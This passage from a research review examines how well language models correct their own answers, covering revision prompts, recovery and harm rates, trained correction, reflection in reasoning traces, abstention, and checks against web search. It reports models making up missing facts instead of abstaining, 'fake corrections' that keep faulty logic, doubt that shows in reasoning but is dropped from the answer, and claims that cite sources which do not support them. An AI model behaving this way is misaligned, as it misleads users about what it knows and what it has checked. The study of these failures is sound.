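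In one example, GPT-3.5 was given a CommonSenseQA question about where you can find a snake in tall grass, and it correctly chose "field". When prompted to find problems with that answer, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and near water. It was then prompted to use this feedback to improve its answer, and it switched to "tropical forest". Everything it wrote about snakes was true, but looking for problems had led it away from the question. It stayed with "field" when the prompt asked it only to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one.

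On the full CommonSenseQA set, the "find problems" prompts lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 84.1% to 73.6%, while the neutral prompts raised it to 84.6%. Liu and colleagues tested four models on six sets of questions, and with neutral prompts every model's average score rose by between 0.6 and 1.1 points. Prompt wording can therefore account for much of the lost accuracy, but neutral wording brings only a small gain.

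They also blame randomness in sampling, which sometimes makes a model overturn an answer it would otherwise have kept. GPT-3.5 got worse at revising as randomness rose, though GPT-4 held steady. Randomness can't fully explain the earlier losses, since Huang and colleagues had turned it off for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 and both still lost accuracy.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can do better on a second attempt because the review gives it more reasoning to draw on, much as an instruction to think step by step does. One of their results supports this. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA without reasoning and then reasoned during the review, its accuracy rose from 75.35% to 75.92%. When it reasoned before its first answer, it scored 75.92% with no review. In this case, the review only made up for reasoning that the first prompt had left out.

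*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that when small models correct themselves, reasoning beyond a certain length is associated with lower accuracy. Harder questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the length may not be the cause.

Zhang ran a larger test of wording on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Eleven open-weight models revised the same first answers under five instructions. One was neutral, two urged the model to keep its answer with different degrees of force, and two urged it to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral instruction. Stronger urging to switch made more additional correct answers wrong than it corrected wrong ones. Liu and colleagues also found neutral wording safest, but in their tests it was enough to raise accuracy.

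### Tasks where the model can check its work

If the first premise holds for some tasks and fails for others, the gains should follow the same pattern. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tests this prediction by comparing first and revised answers from Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a "Gemini Pro" entry that combines two models because Google withdrew the first partway through. The tests include 234 SAT problems, the hard reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), and 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The models revised their SAT answers directly but wrote a separate critique before revising on BBEH and HLE.

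SAT produced large accuracy gains for almost every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of all the problems. The paper reports that revision removed 65.66% of errors on average, but its accuracy figures give about 68.5% when each model counts equally. Gemini 3 Pro raises both averages considerably because it fixed all of its errors, though it had made only about seven. Revision removed 57% of the five models' combined errors.

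For DeepSeek V3.1, the balance between recovery and harm changes from task to task. The rates here come from the published transitions.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| BBEH, free answers | 35.3% | 47.0% | 22% | 7% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0% | 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |

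On HLE, the model corrected 30 of its 173 wrong answers and changed 17 of its 27 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose by 6.5 points because the model had few right answers to begin with. At the same rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would have lost about 23 points.

It is doubtful that DeepSeek V3.1 was detecting errors on HLE at all. If each question had five options, a model that replaced 63% of its answers, right or wrong, with another option picked at random would repair about 16% of its errors. DeepSeek V3.1 repaired 17%. Its first-pass accuracy was also below the 20% expected from random guessing on such questions, so changing answers at random would be expected to raise it. The paper marks the gain as statistically significant, but 30 repairs against 17 harms is a narrow margin.

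Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of answers changed from right to wrong, at 13.25% of all questions on multiple-choice BBEH. It changed 53 right answers to wrong ones and 51 wrong answers to right ones, so its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, the same model replaced 98.7% of its clues on review and its score fell. The third premise fails badly there, because the model replaced nearly all its clues regardless of their quality.

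GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 rated each of BBEH's 23 kinds of task on how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning needed. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Word sorting, which was rated high on verifiability, gained 7.9 points, while film recommendation, which was rated near the bottom on both measures, lost 4.3.

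Verifiability predicts the gains only loosely. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, gained the most, at 16.2 points, despite a middling verifiability score. For two of the five models, the correlation was not statistically significant. First-pass accuracy barely correlated with the gains (0.05), so the pattern probably doesn't arise just because hard tasks leave more errors to fix. The evidence from 23 tasks scored by language models can support only a rough rule.

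The SAT result also looks less convincing by the standards of Kamoi and colleagues. The first prompt asks for an assignment that satisfies every clause, while the second tells the model to be a strict and skeptical verifier and check the clauses one by one. This advice adds no information about the particular problem, so it could have been included in the first prompt, where it might have prevented some of the errors. The experiment also didn't test whether using the extra calls for fresh attempts would have worked better. Fresh attempts would be easy to use for SAT, since a program can check them all and keep one that works.

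### Twenty-nine models on three tests

Zhang's main experiment covers more models and fewer kinds of task. Besides BoolQ and GSM8K, it uses Corr2Cause, a set of 2,246 yes/no questions about whether a list of correlations supports a causal claim. Each pairing of a model with a test counts as one setting.

| Test | Settings | Accuracy fell | Unchanged | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
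| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 3 | 14 |

The results were worst on BoolQ, as expected from the break-even formula, since most of the models started with more than 80% of their answers right. The losses were less than one point in 12 of the 20 settings, but Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Random guessing on yes/no questions would score about 50%, so the model must have either reversed most of its right answers or replied in a form that the software couldn't read, which Zhang counts as wrong.

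The low first-pass scores on GSM8K seem to come from the test set-up. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7% on its first answers, but 83.6% on the same test in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

On Corr2Cause, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B all began with an accuracy of exactly 84.77%. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and one explanation is that each model gave the same answer, probably "no", to every question. If so, the best result on this test, Qwen3-Coder-30B's gain of 27.6 points, brought it to 83.7%, which is still a point below the score from always giving that answer.

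Because of these problems, the spread of results matters more than the exact counts. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 settings, and neither the model nor the test alone was enough to predict the direction of the change.

### Deciding when to revise

If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could ask for it only when it is likely to help. Zhang tested a gate that does this, using a small statistical classifier separate from the language model. The classifier's inputs are features of the first answer, such as its token probabilities, the gap between "yes" and "no", its length, and whether it came in the required format. Training requires questions with known answers for which the language model has already revised every first answer. The classifier learns to predict from the features whether a revision is likely to fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. For each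 new question, the gate either sends the first answer to the user or asks the language model for a revision and sends that instead.

Because the gate acts before the revision, it also typically cut the number of tokens the models used for revising on BoolQ by more than half.

Its clearest success was with Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. The first answers were 80.8% accurate. Revising all of them lowered accuracy to 72.3%, but using the gate raised it to 86.0%. The gate let through 276 revisions that corrected a wrong answer and 106 that replaced a right answer with a wrong one, a net gain of 170 right answers out of 3,270. So this model could repair many of its errors, and features of the first answer gave a fair indication of which ones.

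On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. With the gate, accuracy stayed at 56.1%, as though the gate had rejected every useful revision. A gate should therefore be compared with both always keeping the first answer and always revising. On GSM8K, for example, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.6% with a gate, but revision without one reached 43.0%.

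Zhang also tried choosing one of the three policies for each setting. In 10 of the 82 settings, the chosen policy still did worse than keeping the first answers.

He calls all the gate results exploratory because he could not match every figure to the saved program settings that produced it. Some older versions of the training code chose their cut-off points using the same data on which they reported results, which tends to make a gate look better than it is. The newer code reports any overlap between training and test questions but doesn't prevent it. The figures are also inconsistent in three settings, where the gate is recorded as sending every answer for revision. Accuracy with the gate should then be identical to accuracy with revision throughout, but it differs. The 86.0% is therefore a reason to test gates again under cleaner conditions, but it isn't yet reliable enough to plan around.

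Even a sound gate of this kind would tend to miss confident errors, because much of its input measures how certain the model is.

### Free answers and multiple choice

The answer format also matters. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions in two formats, one where the models wrote their own answers and one where they picked from a list. One set of questions asked what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other contained factual questions that invite common misconceptions. The models reviewed their answers up to five times.

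When the models wrote freely, they often changed their answers. In the first round or two, many of the changes corrected errors, such as by replacing a misconception with the truth. In later rounds, more of the changes made answers worse, and accuracy levelled off or fell. Rahmani and colleagues call this semantic drift, in which each revision can move the answer a little further from the question.

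When choosing from a list of options, the models mostly kept their first answers, whether right or wrong. Rahmani and colleagues attribute this to inertia, meaning that an option with a low initial probability rarely gains enough to overtake the first choice. But they infer this from how rarely the answers changed, and a model that simply repeated itself would produce the same pattern. The two formats also had different scoring rules, so the trends within each format are more informative than the gap between them.

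Multiple-choice questions don't guarantee stable answers. On CommonSenseQA, which is also multiple choice, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round. The studies used different models and different instructions. Rahmani and colleagues asked only for a review of the previous responses, whereas the wording that Liu and colleagues criticised asks the model to find problems. With a short list of options, a model may rarely change its answer when asked only to review it, but still change it readily when asked to find problems.

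The rise and later fall in free answers also suggests that recovery and harm rates change from round to round, whereas Yang and colleagues' formula assumes they stay constant. In these experiments, rounds after the second rarely improved the results.

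## Correction during reasoning, before the user sees an answer

In the experiments so far, a separate message asked the model to review its answer after it had finished. Reasoning models can also review their work unprompted, in the text they write before answering. Typically, the model reaches a result, writes "Wait, let me check that", and sometimes arrives at a different result.

### Why training on final answers can reward backtracking

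Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, used a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

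advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Suppose also that one of the right attempts went straight to the answer, while the other made a sign error, wrote "Wait, that can't be right" and started again. Training reinforces both equally, so backtracking can become more common without anyone labelling it as good.

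But an attempt that needlessly rechecks a right answer five times earns the same reward. A model can also earn more reward by making fewer mistakes in the first place, so this kind of training may not teach correction at all.

### SCoRe, a method that trained for correction directly

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried to train Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to improve its answers to competition maths problems on a second attempt. Before that attempt, they told the model there might be an error in its first answer, but not whether there was one. Before any training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

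The first approach was to train the model to imitate recorded corrections. STaR kept the model's own successful revisions, and Pair-SFT matched a wrong answer with a right one to the same problem. The recovery and harm rates in the table come from the published transitions.

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
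| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons why training on the recordings helped so little. First, the recorded errors came from the model before training, and a trained model makes different ones. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at repairing a fixed set of old answers but worse at repairing its own new ones. Second, the models tended to give their best first attempt and then barely edit it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own new attempts addresses the mismatch in errors, but it also produced models that barely edited their first answers.

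Their solution, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the untrained model would write. The model therefore keeps making its old mistakes and can earn more only by revising better. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

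If α were 2, the second attempt would receive a reward of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the change in the accuracy gap between the first and second attempts, from −11.2 to +4.4. Only 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers. The other 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, so on maths SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. Final accuracy was 11.8 points higher than the model's first-attempt accuracy before SCoRe training, and 7.4 of those points came from better first attempts.

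On code, by contrast, an older model trained with SCoRe, Gemini 1.0 Pro, scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. Training widened the gap between the two attempts mostly because the model fixed more of its wrong first answers. On maths, SCoRe gained 7.4 points from majority voting over 32 independent solutions per problem, and 10.5 points when half of the 32 were corrections instead.

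### How often reflection changes the answer

SCoRe still relied on an instruction to revise. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what reasoning models do without one. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight open-weight models on five sets of maths problems. They used a separate language model to mark every line that contained a candidate answer, and counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection.

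More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer already given. In most cases, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took between 17% and 48% of the tokens, but the final answers were only about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidate answers.

That 2% isn't a recovery rate, because it includes every reflection on an answer that was already right. Qwen3-8B, for instance, averaged almost seven candidates per trace on Math500, the easiest set, and most of them were probably repeats of a right answer. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of first candidates that were wrong gives a fairer figure, the net share of errors removed. This understates the recovery rate whenever reflection also changes some right answers to wrong ones.

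| Model | Math500 | Olympiad Bench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 67% | 19% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Magistral-Small | 50% | 28% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33% | 18% | 10% |

Reflection may remove half or more of the errors on the easiest problems, but it removes very few on AIME, a hard school competition. The Math500 column may overstate the effect, because if the extractor mistook an intermediate result for an answer, it would look like an error that the model later repaired. Human checkers judged about 6% of the extracted candidates to be wrong in position or form, while only 4.8% of DeepSeek-R1's first candidates on Math500 were wrong answers.

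Kang and colleagues also tried stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. This saved 30% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. That means about a quarter more wrong answers, though they consider the drop modest.

In their training experiments, as in SCoRe's, the gains came mostly from better first answers. After reinforcement learning, first-candidate accuracy in two models was 4.6 and 7.7 points higher, while reflection contributed only 0.3 and 0.1 points more. They also fine-tuned two other models on traces containing either many successful corrections or none, and found no consistent difference in how often the models repaired an error.

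### Replications and disputes in 2026

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* that later solutions in a reasoning trace do more harm than good. They compared the first solution with later ones for five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. By their counts, which leave out cases where both were right, later solutions corrected between 1% and 8% of wrong first ones. For every model on both tests, later solutions more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

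The low recovery rate fits Kang and colleagues' results on hard problems, but the net loss doesn't. On AIME 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B spoiled almost three right answers for every wrong one it repaired, whereas Kang and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.8%. Part of this difference may come from what is counted. Kang and colleagues compare the first candidate with the final answer, so a bad alternative solution doesn't count as a loss if the model then returns to its first one. It is therefore unsettled whether correction has a small benefit on hard maths, and neither result supports a large one.

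Jiang and colleagues also tested when a correction can still succeed, by inserting a remark that signalled an early error into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. When the remark came during the first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67% of the time and made what they call a fake correction 32% of the time, rewording the step but keeping the faulty logic. When it came during later solutions, true corrections fell to about 5%, while fake corrections rose to 64% and refusals to 31%.

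d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for visible changes of strategy and found them in only about 6% of more than a million traces, most of them from small models. On maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right in 14% of the traces with such a change and 33% of those without. This doesn't show that changing course does damage. A model has more reason to change course when an attempt is already going badly, and such attempts would often have failed anyway.

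Their second experiment avoids this difficulty. They asked the model each question again with an added line telling it to reconsider, and accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. There were 50,574 changes from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Sampling a second answer without the added line would produce about equal numbers of each, so the line did help. On cryptic crosswords the numbers were 5,380 and 5,004, which is little better than sampling again would produce.

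Prompts can also make a model's checks more thorough. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 reasoning steps into seventeen types and found that checks made after an answer were mostly superficial. When they prompted for richer reflection in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, the model got 43 right. Because all 62 cases had ended in a wrong answer, the test couldn't measure how often the same prompt would turn a right answer wrong.

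### Repairing errors that researchers insert

When a model makes its own mistake, it is hard to tell whether it failed to spot the mistake or couldn't solve the problem. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on planted errors instead. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered one detail, such as a decimal point or an operator, and the first model continued as if the altered text were its own.

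In one problem, Eliza's overtime rate is 1.2 times her normal rate, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no special reasoning training, calculated an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and changed the rate to $12.

| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | GSM8K, with planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
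| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

The larger ordinary models recovered in about two out of five cases on these school arithmetic problems, and the smaller ones in about one out of ten. Reasoning training seems to strengthen an ability that was already present, although R1 is also by far the largest model in the table. QwQ's ability was fragile, as its accuracy fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when the opening came from a different model, apparently because it no longer used its usual self-checking style.

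Some repairs were open, like Llama's, while in others the right number appeared later without comment. Silver and colleagues describe both kinds but don't count them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes them with a planted claim that the Golgi apparatus produces a cell's energy. A model may correct the claim openly, continue with the correct account of mitochondria without mentioning the error, or adopt the claim.

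Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. Many contradict the question, which the model can still read, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a model would be unlikely to make them itself. Models also tend to correct errors more readily in a user's text than in their own, a "blind spot" discussed in the section on growing errors. Errors are even easier to find when the model is told that one exists. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gave a small Qwen model worked arithmetic with one planted error and asked for the first wrong step, and the model sometimes picked the right step.

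### More thought cannot supply a missing fact

Eliza's overtime rate was in the question. The opening date of the Harle lighthouse isn't, so a model that never learned it should abstain, but reinforcement on final answers gives it little reason to. If every training problem has an answer and only right answers earn a reward, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong guess. (Some newer methods do reward abstention, and a later section covers them.)

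*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how reasoning training affects abstention. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, call for a personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out essential information, as when an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention its weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made their own maths and science problems of this second kind by deleting the facts given before the question.

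The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It counted caveats and partial answers as abstentions, which is a broader definition than the one in this report.

Across 20 models, abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical set with missing patient details. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with reasoning training, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse even on maths and science problems, where they often made up the deleted information and used it to reach an answer.

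Both of those models learned to reason by imitating other models' traces, so the 24% doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 family provides more direct evidence because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages, then fell after reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

More time to reason didn't help models abstain either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed level on one maths set and fell on another. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. However, a system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

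No one could answer most of these questions, which is different from one model not knowing a particular fact. The best-known results on missing facts come from PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures. In its April 2025 system card, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. All three are reasoning models, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the increase.

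Those models are well out of date, and the pattern hasn't held for all of their successors. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, although both are reasoning models, so a model can be trained to reason and still abstain often.

### What outsiders can infer when the reasoning is hidden

Nearly all the evidence on repairs comes from open-weight models, because the methods depend on access to the reasoning. Silver and colleagues had to make each model continue from altered text, which many closed models don't support. With a closed model, a researcher can still vary the reasoning effort and compare the final answers. If accuracy rises, the extra reasoning probably helped, but the researcher can't tell from the answers whether the model's first candidate was better or the model repaired it.

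Summaries of a model's reasoning can leave out answers that the model dropped, and even a full trace can omit corrections. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's detector relied on cues such as "wait" and "actually", so it would miss a change of approach that the model never put into words.

A model can also express doubt in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues showed their judge the reasoning traces as well as the final replies, it found more expressions of uncertainty, often followed by a definite answer. Some of this doubt was just habit, since s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself, and counting the traces produced more false alarms on answerable questions. But some of the doubt concerned questions that had no answer, and a user who saw only the final reply would not have seen it.

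## Correction with search and other outside evidence

A model that never learned when the Harle lighthouse opened can't find the date by reasoning for longer, but a web search might find it. Search can also help a model that has learned the date but wrongly answers 1847. The model reviews its answer with the same parameters that produced it, so whatever caused the error may also cause it to accept 1847 on review. A source can be wrong too, but usually for different reasons than the model.

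Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that 1847 is right, and that on review the model approves 90% of right dates and 75% of wrong ones. Its approval raises the chance that 1847 is right from 50% to only 55%:

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.55

Suppose the harbour records give the date as 1847, with a 95% chance that they would show this date if it were right and a 2% chance if it were wrong. The same calculation gives a 98% probability that the date is right. The model's approval is weak evidence because the model would probably have approved a wrong date as well.

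A web page that copied its date from a chatbot would be little better than having the model recheck its own answer. Even a good source helps only if the model finds it, reads it correctly and reports it accurately.

### Chain-of-Verification and CRITIC

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early attempt to make a model's checks more independent of its first answer. The same model carries out all four steps:

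1. It drafts an answer, such as "The Harle lighthouse opened in 1847. Thomas Orme designed it."
2. It reads the draft and writes checking questions, such as "When did the Harle lighthouse open?" and "Who designed the Harle lighthouse?"
3. It answers these questions and compares the answers with the draft.
4. It rewrites the draft to fix any inconsistencies.

The third step has three versions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and their answers together, with the draft in its input. In the two-step version, it answers the questions from a separate prompt that leaves out the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question from a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other answers.

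Answering the questions separately from the draft helps because a model that can still read "opened in 1847" is likely to repeat that date. If the model wrote 1847 only by chance during sampling, it may write 1874 when given a fresh prompt, and the conflict between the two dates then reveals a problem. Asking "Did it open in 1847?" would lose some of this benefit because it puts the draft's date back into the input.

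The factored version needs more model calls. With five checking questions, it takes eight: one for the draft, one for the questions, five for the answers and one for the rewrite. Even then, basic Chain-of-Verification is still intrinsic self-correction, because the model has to choose between 1847 and 1874 without a source. If it never learned the date, both are guesses, and if it firmly learned the wrong date, its answer to the checking question will match the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this criticism for fields like engineering, where answers often depend on detailed and recent information.

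CRITIC, another method from 2023, also has the model draft, check and rewrite, but the model checks its draft with outside tools, such as a search engine for facts or a short program for calculations. For the lighthouse, CRITIC could find a page that gives the opening date, whereas Chain-of-Verification could only ask the model again. Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, since many current models can search the web while writing an answer.

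### Short questions and search

Search works very well on short factual questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites 95.1% accuracy for GPT-5 Thinking with web search on SimpleQA. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions or reference answers are faulty, so there is little room left to improve.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports results from a test with one set of questions for stored knowledge and another for search. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on stored knowledge and 73.2% on search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. Because the questions differ, the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure what search adds. But the models were 46 points apart on stored knowledge and only 11 apart on search, which suggests search can make up for much of what a model doesn't know.

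### How HalluHard checks a claim

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test longer answers, in which a model makes many claims and has to cite a source for each. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. One legal question is whether a court should admit testimony that a mechanic said, the night before an alleged assault, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000.

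A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, which makes three turns in all.

For law, research and medicine, a program extracts claims that come with a citation. An automated judge then searches the web for the cited source in up to five rounds, opens full pages and PDFs where necessary, and picks out the most relevant passages. It gives two verdicts on each claim:

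- Does the source exist, and are its details correct?
- Does the source support the claim?

A claim counts as a hallucination if either answer is no, but an admission of uncertainty does not. In programming, where models rarely cite anything, the judge looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and a single one fails the whole response.

This is a strict standard. For law, the judge is told to reject a citation if any detail is wrong, such as the year or page, and to reject a claim if the source supports only part of it. A true statement with an error in its citation therefore counts as a hallucination, so the rates don't measure the share of claims that are false. They also exclude anything the model said without citing a source.

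To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three cited fields and checked up to five claims per response, or at most 1,500 claims per field for each model. They used all 200 programming questions.

### Results with and without search

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
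| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer with search, and lowered it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The averages hide large differences between fields. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came from research and medicine, where it had been wrong or unsupported more than four times out of five. In two cases the rate rose slightly with search, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 Thinking in law and by 3.3 points for Opus in programming, though increases this small may well be chance. (The average also mixes units, because the programming figures are shares of responses and the others are shares of claims.)

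In law, reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's hallucination rate more than search did. Without search, the rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 25.7% at high effort. With search and the default medium effort, it was 35.6%. More reasoning didn't always help, since low effort gave a lower rate than medium. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort level tested. Fan and colleagues point out that stronger reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more claims, which creates more chances for error.

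The fall from 60.0% to 30.2% includes errors that search prevented as well as any it corrected, because a model with search can look things up before it answers. The two runs also produced different claims, so the fall is not a recovery rate. This hardly matters to a user, but it means HalluHard can't show how often a model abandons a wrong answer after finding a source that contradicts it.

These rates depend heavily on the test. On LongFact, which asks about topics the web covers well, Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% even without browsing. HalluHard's questions are designed to require obscure details and exact citations. Both companies have since released newer models.

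### A real source with a false claim attached

The project page for the *HalluHard* benchmark gives a sample conversation in which a user asks for a simple way to test models for hallucination. The model recommends SimpleQA, cites the 2024 paper that introduced it, and adds that its questions cover diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time, which is nearly the opposite of what the model claimed. The citation itself is correct, so a user would have to read the paper to discover the mistake.

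Search is much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing claims that cite a real source but aren't supported by it. Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. The last column of the table gives the rate of the second kind, which is the overall hallucination rate minus the rate of failed sources.

| Research questions | Source missing or miscited | Claim unsupported | Real source, unsupported claim |
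|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes Opus's unsupported claims as falling "much less" than its failed sources. That is true in relative terms, since unsupported claims fell by 65% and failed sources by 82%. But unsupported claims fell more in percentage points, by 54 compared with 32 for failed sources. Part of that fall came from the drop in failed sources, because a claim with an invented source nearly always counted as unsupported too.

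The last column removes this overlap. Search halved the share of Opus's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With search, when GPT-5.2 Thinking cited a real source, the source still failed to support the claim about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for Opus.

Fan and colleagues suggest the models' choice of sources explains much of this. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. GPT more often cited research papers, while Claude cited far more encyclopedic sources, which are usually ordinary web pages. If so, GPT-5.2 Thinking was often citing papers it had found but not read in full, and Opus's lower rate may partly reflect sources that were easier to open rather than more careful reading.

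The judge also makes mistakes. In a sample of more than 120 claims from ten responses, it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of verdicts about sources but only 87.9% of verdicts about support. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the support verdicts. If the judge marked 12% of supported claims as unsupported and 12% of unsupported claims as supported, Opus's true rates of unsupported claims would be about 95% without search and 23% with it. The benefit of search would then be larger than published, but the sample is too small to make that correction with confidence.

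### Obscure facts and the decision to search

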